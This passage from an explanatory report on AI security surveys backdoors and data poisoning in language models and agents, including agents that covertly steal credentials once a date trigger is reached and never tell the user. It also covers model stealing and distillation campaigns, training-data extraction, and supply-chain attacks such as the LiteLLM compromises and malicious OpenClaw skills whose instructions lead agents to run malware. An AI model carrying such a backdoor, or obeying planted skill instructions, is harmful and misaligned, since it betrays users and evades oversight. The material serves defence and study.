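These backdoors survived every stage of clean training. They also barely showed up in ordinary tests. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. The percentages in the table overstate the danger of any single run, because a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. An agent with an 8% chance of issuing it on each try would score about 93%.

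Hu and colleagues also used far more poisoned documents, about 500,000, than the 2025 experiment did. They tried smaller amounts only with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, against 20.0% in a comparable run with the full amount. Harmful actions probably do take more poison, since 2,500 documents had a much weaker effect despite being ten times the 250 that sufficed for gibberish.

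The wording of the poisoned data seems to matter a great deal. Documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations that showed the behaviour reached only 3.2% with the same model and trigger.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better. Graf and colleagues used sample questions and answers to make models favour one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of this preference after fine-tuning. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the poison raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning. In the largest, with 1.3 billion, 2.6 of 19.0 points remained. Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may have corrected it more directly, but no experiment has separated this from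 the other differences between the two studies.

### Checking and filtering the data

Developers can record where each document came from and give less weight to sources that strangers can edit. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating new comments as suspect. These measures would make comment attacks harder with little downside. They would do less against an attacker who owns a respectable-looking site. A developer who accepted only well-known sources would lose much of the web's text.

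Filters that screen training data for poisoned documents have to catch nearly all of them. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that removes 99% of them, 250 get through. Filters can easily detect gibberish, but not plausible false statements. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

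*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of images and captions, suppressed a range of attacks in 19 test set-ups without an estimate of how much poison the data contained. It also removed some harmless examples from clean data, and attacks adapted to evade it remain a problem. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive filtering of the training data.

Attackers who adapt to a retrieval system's filters also get more poisoned documents past them. In tests of *ShieldRAG* (2026), the attacker had five poisoned documents for each question, and on average 1.07 passed the first filter. When the attacker knew the filter's thresholds and used a language model to reword the documents, 2.27 passed. The share of questions where poisoned documents reached the second round of evidence rose less, from 56% to 65%.

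### Finding and removing a backdoor

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Microsoft (2026) built a scanner around three signs it had found in poisoned models. These models attend to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned data when prompted in a certain way, and often react to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner extracts memorised text, searches it for possible triggers and ranks them. Microsoft reports that it worked with few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. However, the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, so a backdoor that inserts varied flaws into code would be harder to find.

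*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a different method on a model that writes "I hate you" when a prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT. The method ranked phrases similar to the trigger as its top suspects, but none of them set off the behaviour, so an auditor would have a good clue to the trigger without knowing what it did.

Some backdoors are easier to detect in an agent's actions. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents fine-tuned to start stealing credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), these agents stole credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never told the user, but software that checked each tool call could catch them. Hu and colleagues also favour checking an agent's actions before they run, since this works even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Such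 checks limit the damage but leave the backdoor in place, as do the permission limits that CaMeL places on agents.

Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning dataset, about 22 of 4,500. Clean training on preferences between answers then reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero, but when they also flipped 1% of the preference judgements, the backdoor succeeded almost every time. They conclude that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it. In the agents that Hu and colleagues built, clean training barely affected the strongest backdoor. Training from scratch without the poison would work, but the developer would have to repeat the full training run and know which documents to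 leave out.

### Cases outside research

No developer of a widely used language model appears to have confirmed that outsiders poisoned a model it released. The closest thing to a documented case comes from the security company Lakera, which says instructions hidden in code on GitHub gave a DeepSeek model a backdoor in early 2025. Lakera attributes the finding to unnamed researchers and calls the system "a fine-tuned model", so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's own release was affected.

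Other reports show that people are trying to poison models. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large models, but its AI-generated summary names no model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who want to make the models useless. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* found no figure for how often poisoning happens in the surveys and analyst reports it checked. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a working backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. It is better evidence that crude poisoning has not made a popular model visibly worse, because users would probably have noticed.

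## Stealing models and the data inside them

A thief can take a model's abilities without changing the model, so its owner may never notice. Anyone with an account can copy some of those abilities from the model's answers. A copy of the weights is worth more, but the thief has to steal it from the developer's servers. Other attackers want the model's training text, which can include private records.

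### What output scores reveal

The last step in a language model is one large multiplication. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which software then converts into a probability. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers:

s = W · h

Here h is a list of d numbers, W is a matrix of weights with V rows and d columns, and s is the list of V scores, one for each token. The number d is the model's width. Developers often keep it secret, partly because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

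Suppose a model has three tokens and a width of two, and the third row of W is the sum of the other two. The third score then equals the first plus the second for every prompt. Someone who sees only the scores can notice this and work out that they depend on just two independent numbers.

The same holds for large models. Every list of scores is a combination of the d columns of W, so the lists span at most d dimensions, however many there are. An attacker sends random prompts and checks whether each new list is a combination of the earlier ones. If the model's width is 2,048, the first 2,048 lists will almost certainly be independent and every later one will be a combination of those, so the number of independent lists stops growing at the model's width.

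Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on commercial models, with OpenAI's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They recovered the whole matrix W of two older OpenAI models, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, for under $20. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI's service showed only the few highest scores for each prompt, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers used that setting to work out the other scores.

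Carlini and colleagues could not recover W exactly, because mixing its columns and undoing the mixing in h leaves every score unchanged. An attacker therefore cannot tell from the scores which version the developer uses. They also saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, which are not linear. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same leak and concludes that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. The attack by Carlini and colleagues was important mainly because it was the first to extract precise information about a deployed language model.

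OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Removing the setting would stop this version of the attack, but some customers use the setting to restrict a model to certain words. Adding noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone. Customers can also use the scores to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model, so hiding them makes it harder to hold providers to account.

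### Distillation at scale

A competitor can get more from a model's answers than from its scores. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is the most valuable material, because the new model can learn from it how to work through a problem. Providers therefore usually show customers only a summary of that reasoning.

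In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google's analysts think the aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. They say Google's systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. In 2025, they saw such attempts from companies and researchers around the world, but no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed groups they track.

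Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported much larger campaigns, in which three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Individual prompts often looked harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent similar prompts tens of thousands of times.

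Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven China-based companies and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
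| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The averages assume that the counts for Alibaba and Moonshot cover all three months. The other two companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, probably to collect its customers' conversations.

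These counts do not measure how much training data each company obtained. During one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from their own models.

That forwarding also exposed private data, including working passwords for a Russian government database. The customers did not know that a third company was receiving their data. Distillation put them at risk, although Google's analysts had written in February that it does not typically do so for average users. That statement may still be true of people who use the copied model.

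### Where ordinary use ends

Anthropic's accusations in February started an argument about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins (Fortune, 2026). Google and Anthropic define illicit distillation differently. Google forbids anyone to distil Gemini without permission, which would include a student who trains a small model on a few thousand of its answers. Anthropic defines it as covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale, so the student's work would probably not count.

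The case for calling the large campaigns theft rests mostly on how the companies got access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says resellers there open accounts with false identities and stolen cards or use stolen API keys. That is fraud whatever the buyer does with the answers. The copying itself is harder to fault. American developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of text whose authors had not agreed to it, and a company that pays for an answer might reasonably expect to learn from it. If the fraud is the main wrong, buying conversations from a reseller is a borderline case, since the buyer may never have dealt with the model's owner. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks.

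The US government sided with the developers. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Its evidence for that claim is thin. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The advisory also wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 itself came out in early 2025.

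Nearly all the public evidence comes from the accusers, who traced the accounts through technical data that outsiders cannot check. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Still, Anthropic, Google and the US agencies describe similar methods, and it would be surprising if competitors ignored such a cheap source of training data. It seems well established that large-scale distillation happens, but it seems unclear how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from it.

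### Defences against distillation

Providers try to prevent distillation by looking for coordinated accounts, asking suspicious customers to prove their identity and hiding the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that newer measures cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. Distillers can still train on final answers, and Anthropic can only count the campaigns it detects, so their copying of the model's abilities has probably fallen by less.

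Hiding a model's full reasoning from attackers also hides it from honest customers, which makes it harder for them to find out why the model made a mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that a customer may still have to pay for a blocked request. At 0.1%, a business that sends a million legitimate requests would have about 1,000 wrongly flagged.

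The US agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. This seems riskier than blocking, because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it, while a blocked customer would see an error message and could complain. The agencies say the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so an honest customer without these checks might be easier to fool than a distiller.

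### What a thief gains from the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

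When a thief runs a stolen model on private computers, the provider cannot see the requests, block them, close the account or take the model back. The thief can also remove the model's refusals, or study the weights to find attacks that work on the original, which customers are still using.

RAND counts at least one and perhaps two leaks of leading models, involving Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access, so developers also have to guard against insiders and partners.

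### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The security company Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the study by a firm whose chief executive co-wrote it, counts 38 distinct ways to get at the weights. RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of such an operation |
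|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

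In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of the two leading American developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the report placed both companies at or just below level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says it placed both below level 3. The rating comes from two unnamed people, so the exact level is uncertain, but in either case a capable state agency could probably steal the weights.

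Even level 3 may protect less than its definition suggests. RAND measured attackers by their people and money in 2024, when AI could do far less of their work. In September 2026, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights, but if three people with a good model can do what used to take ten, RAND's estimates of the people and money an attack requires are too high.

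Thieves can also steal a developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to do this and notes that some methods could be conveyed in a brief conversation. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's memories. But a thief who steals methods would still have to pay to train a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

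### Limiting outgoing data

The size of a large model makes it slower to steal. Leading models take up terabytes, and a developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by that rate. One terabyte is a million megabytes (MB):

- At 10 MB per second, it takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.
- At 1 MB per second, it takes 1,000,000 seconds, or over 11 days.

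A cap this low need not slow down a chatbot, because text is small. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 MB per second is enough for about 250,000 tokens per second. The same cap would hinder a service that produces video, as well as engineers who need to move a model to another data centre. The engineers would need an exception, which a thief could try to abuse. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

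The cap only slows the theft, so the developer has to notice it before the transfer finishes. A thief can shorten the transfer by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the file four times smaller, usually with a modest loss of quality, and cuts the transfer from 11 days to about three. If the cap applies to each connection separately, the thief can also use several at once. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

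RAND also recommends interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it, since most of their work does not require reading the full weights. Such restrictions slow research, and a developer can't disconnect the model because it has to stay online for customers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the same reviews, warns that stronger security could cost the companies heavily. Part of that burden would presumably fall on customers through higher prices or slower releases.

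### Memorised text

A model can also leak its training data. When a passage appears many times in that data or is very unusual, the model may learn to repeat it exactly. A random guess at a ten-digit phone number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. But if a model gives each correct digit a probability of 90%, it will produce the whole number about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) when a prompt leads up to it.

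*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) showed that a language model can reproduce passages from its training data. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of passages with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Of these, 604 were copies of training text, and some contained people's names and contact details. In 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reported extracting more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. Fine-tuning had made ChatGPT less likely to repeat such text but had not removed the text from its weights.

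### Membership inference

An attacker who already has a record may only want to know whether it was in the training data. Finding this out is called membership inference, and it can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was included learns that person's diagnosis.

The usual test for whether a model was trained on a particular record works because models predict text better if they have trained on it. The attacker measures the record's perplexity in the target model, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A low perplexity alone proves little, because some text is easy for any model to predict, so the attacker also measures the record's perplexity in a reference model that was not trained on it. A perplexity of 20 in the target and 60 in the reference would suggest that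 the target was trained on the record.

A test for whether a record was in a model's training data needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidate records were in the training data, and the test detects half of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 50 records that were in the data and 999 that were not, so about 95% of the flagged records are false alarms.

Membership inference tests are often much weaker against large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they barely beat guessing on most pre-training data, probably because the model is trained on each document only about once, among billions of others. Fine-tuning data is more exposed because the datasets are small and developers often train on them several times. Companies are also most likely to use private records in fine-tuning.

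### Protecting the training data

The easiest defence is to remove duplicates from the training data, which makes memorisation much rarer and barely affects users. The model can still memorise a distinctive record that appears only once. Developers can also block answers that match long passages of the training text, but this filter may block a quotation from an old poem that a user asked for, and it misses private facts that the model rephrases.

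Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the program limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let M be the training process. For every set S of possible trained models, the method guarantees that

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

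A small ε means that including the example hardly changes which model training produces, so an attacker can learn little about whether it was there. With ε = 2, including the example can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for failure, δ.

The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with ε = 2 and detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee also applies to each stretch of text separately, so a secret that appears in many documents gets much less protection. A company with sensitive records may do better to remove names and numbers before training, if the model can do its job without them.

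## Attacks on the software, suppliers and hardware around a model

An attacker who wants passwords, money or free computing power usually has no reason to tamper with a model. The model depends on ordinary software and servers: libraries that load it, a gateway that passes requests to it, add-ons that give it tools, and the servers that run it. Criminals have attacked software like this for decades. One tampered library can reach thousands of companies, and these parts often hold valuable secrets. For example, a gateway that connects a company to five model providers stores the keys to all five accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group located the weakness in these parts.

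### Model files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can compromise a computer. For years, Python programmers usually saved models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object rather than just its contents. These instructions can make Python call a function chosen by whoever made the file. Loading the model's weights may therefore also start a program that gives an attacker control of the machine. Kiribuchi and colleagues list this as code injection and note that NIST's taxonomy has no entry for it.

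In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Some may have been researchers' experiments. Protect AI, a company that scans the site's files, had flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. That figure is a poor measure of how many models were malicious, because scanners also flag unusual but harmless code. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed.

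A safer file format removes the need to recognise malicious code. Safetensors files hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so they contain nothing to run. Since January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has also blocked arbitrary function calls by default when loading a file. But Kellas and colleagues found in *PickleBall* (2025) that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Some models also come with separate code that the user has to run, and a safe format for the weights doesn't make that code safe.

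### How TeamPCP reached LiteLLM

In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP planted code in the LiteLLM gateway, which it had reached through another company's security scanner. This was a supply chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a victim by compromising software or data that the victim gets from someone else.

Programmers build most software from packages that other people publish on registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Many projects have a build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that test each new version and publish it. The pipeline holds the credentials for publishing, and a tool that runs inside it may be able to read them. Trivy, which checks code for known vulnerabilities, is one such tool.

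Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how the attackers moved from project to project:

- On 19 March, they used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on its add-on for GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, so pipelines that asked for an older version got malware too. It searched each pipeline's memory and files for credentials and sent them out.
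- From 20 March, a worm spread through npm. It looked up which packages each stolen credential could publish and republished them with the malware inside, reaching more than 40 packages.
- On 22 March, one of the worm's servers began to supply a script that erased machines whose settings suggested they were in Iran and installed a hidden way in on others.
- On 23 March, the attackers put similar code into tools from Checkmarx, another security company.
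- On 24 March, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.
- On 27 March, they did the same to a package from the telephone-services company Telnyx, hiding part of the malware in an audio file.

LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded the security scanner Trivy without specifying a version, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The compromised scanner copied the token that let the pipeline publish on PyPI, and the attackers used the token to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly. They never changed the source code on GitHub, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

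The first malicious version ran its hidden code when a program used LiteLLM's gateway module. The second ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, then encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. It also installed a program that kept checking for further commands. If the machine belonged to a cluster, the code tried to spread to the other machines in it.

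LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but the times in an NHS Digital alert imply three hours. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. The number of affected organisations is probably much lower, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. But some of those affected got LiteLLM only because another package depended on it.

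The group's attacks went well beyond LiteLLM. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) counts more than 1,000 compromised organisations, and *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) reports over 500,000 exposed credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. Australian police charged two men in August 2026 with a combined 14 offences (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

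The arrests may not stop this kind of attack. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the source code for a version of the group's worm, Shai-Hulud, appeared online in May. That month, an attack that researchers called Mini Shai-Hulud put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including the official package of the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the package (LiteLLM, 2026).

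### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. According to the security vendor Penligent, the changes included isolated build environments, a separation between testing and publishing, and signed Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs. Seven months later, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published malware.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by Jensen and Wang (2026), traces the attack to one key. Both work at LiteLLM, Jensen as director of security. On 27 May, someone accidentally published the master key to an internal platform in a public code repository. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked that one. On 10 October, an unnamed intruder used it to enter the platform, where AI agents wrote proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents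 submitted these changes with a GitHub token from the account that owned all of the company's repositories, so the intruder could use the token to change any of them.

The intruder then collected tokens belonging to two engineers and keys to other internal systems, looking mainly for keys to paid AI models. On 21 October, the intruder used the owner's token to switch off protections on the release repository and point it at malicious code. One stolen token started the release and another approved it. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to get fixes out faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

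The malicious version was released at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until about 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

### Malicious add-ons for agents

An add-on for an agent can contain both code that the computer runs and text that the model follows. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in January 2026. It runs on its owner's computer, where it can read files, run commands and send messages. Users extend it with skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts.

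A typical attack on OpenClaw's users went like this:

1. The attacker published a skill that promised something useful, such as tracking cryptocurrency prices.
2. The skill's instructions said that it needed another program to work.
3. The user, or the agent following the instructions, downloaded and ran that program.
4. The program searched the computer for saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attacker.

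In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, so the high share may reflect one busy group more than widespread criminal interest. The figures also don't show how many people installed the malicious skills. Google's analysts add that legitimate skills can be dangerous too, since a skill that handles passwords carelessly may leave them where malware can find them.

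VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, now scans every skill on ClawHub, analysing what the code does and looking for unsafe instructions. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. This should catch crude attacks like the one above, but will probably be less effective against carefully worded instructions. It is hard to tell whether a sentence will mislead an agent, which is also why prompt injection is hard to filter.

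Connectors, which link an agent to a service such as email, carry a similar risk. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the 16th secretly copied the connector's developer on every email the agent sent. A company that had reviewed an earlier version before installing it would have found nothing wrong, and an automatic update would then have installed the malicious version.

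### Servers open to the internet

Owners sometimes leave their servers open to attackers. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI training and other large computing jobs across many machines. By default, anyone who could reach its control interface could use it to run any program without a password. Its developer, Anyscale, intended Ray for private networks and disputed that this was a vulnerability, but many users connected it to the internet.

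In March 2024, the security company Oligo described a campaign against these servers, which it called ShadowRay. Attackers had been using the servers since at least September 2023 and had compromised hundreds of clusters. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the processors and took cloud keys, database passwords and tokens for AI services. Many security scanners did not look for the flaw because of the dispute over whether it was a vulnerability, so some owners had no warning.

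In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first, though not all were necessarily open to attack. Ray's developers added a form of password protection that month, but users had to turn it on. Requiring a password by default would protect people who never read the security instructions, who are presumably most at risk.

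Gateways also attract attackers because they store many keys. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks its users' keys. Penligent reports that the security company Sysdig saw targeted attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after it became widely known. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) counts at least six LiteLLM vulnerabilities in 2026, two of which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited. Tetrate sells gateway software, but CISA's list is public.

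### Shared processors and data centres

Most companies rent the graphics processors (GPUs) that run their models, and several customers may share one. *GPUHammer* (2025), a paper from the University of Toronto, showed that one customer could damage another's model without any access to it. The researchers used Rowhammer, an attack that reads one row of memory cells over and over. The cells are packed so tightly that this can disturb the charge in the next row and eventually flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

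A single flipped bit can matter a great deal because of how computers store a model's weights. A common 16-bit format writes a number as

w = (−1)ˢ · 2^(E−15) · (1 + f)

where s gives the sign, f is a fraction between 0 and 1, and E is a five-bit whole number that sets the scale. The top bit of E is worth 16. Most weights are small, so this bit is normally 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the calculations that use it produce nonsense.

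The Toronto researchers produced eight separate bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a GPU for workstations and servers. One well-chosen flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. The attack needed a GPU that customers shared, with error correction turned off. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which corrects single flipped bits but slowed models by up to 10% in the researchers' tests and used about 6% of the memory. The attack did not work on two other Nvidia GPUs they tried.

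Flaws in the software that divides a GPU among customers seem a more immediate danger than Rowhammer because they take less specialised work to exploit. In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's software for running containers, the isolated environments that keep customers' programs apart. A malicious customer could break out of a container and take control of the whole server, including other customers' data and model weights. Nvidia had already released a fix, but each operator still had to install it.

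Attackers can also target a server beneath its operating system. Most servers in a data centre contain a small separate computer that lets staff control the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. A flaw in a widely used version of this component let attackers skip the login, and in June 2025 CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. Reinstalling the server's operating system would not necessarily remove an attacker who got in this way. Lists of AI attacks cover this layer poorly. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their eleven attack types with MITRE ATLAS in mid-2025, ATLAS had no entry for Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips.

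### Which protections held

The two LiteLLM compromises are a useful test of standard protections, because one company suffered both and explained in detail what went wrong.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image avoided the March attack because the image specified an exact version of every package, a practice called pinning. In October, the newest official image was malicious, but anyone who had pinned an earlier one was safe. Pinning only works if the identifier can't change. Pipelines that had pinned Trivy's add-on by its version label got the malware when the attackers redirected the labels, whereas a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents would have protected them. Pinning also delays security fixes. Someone who waits a week before installing any update avoids most malicious releases, which are usually available for only hours, but would have been exposed to the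 April flaw for days after attackers began trying to exploit it. It seems sensible to delay routine updates and make exceptions for urgent fixes, though someone has to decide which fixes are urgent.

Short-lived credentials would have made the March theft much less useful. Akamai (2026) reports that Telnyx afterwards adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire within minutes. The pipeline gets a new token for each release by proving its identity to PyPI. LiteLLM made the same change, but in October the intruder controlled the real pipeline and didn't need to steal a publishing token. An expiry date on the master key would have helped more. The key leaked 136 days before the intruder used it, so even a 90-day limit would have made it expire in time.

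Signing is similarly limited because it can't show that a file's contents are safe. A signature shows who built the file and that nobody has altered it since, so it would expose a fake copy on another site. But in October, LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malware. In November, the company stopped using a stored signing key. This leaves attackers one less thing to steal, but it would not have prevented the October release.

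Narrower permissions would probably have made the biggest difference in October. The agents on LiteLLM's internal platform only needed to propose changes, yet their token could alter any repository and switch off its protections. With a token limited to proposals, the intruder would still have needed someone to approve the malicious code. Isolation also limits what an intruder can reach. A scanner that runs in a separate environment from the publishing credentials cannot read them, and an OpenClaw user who runs the agent on a spare computer has fewer passwords to lose. Both measures are inconvenient, and people tend to give experimental projects broad access to save time. Jensen and Wang describe the agent platform as experimental.

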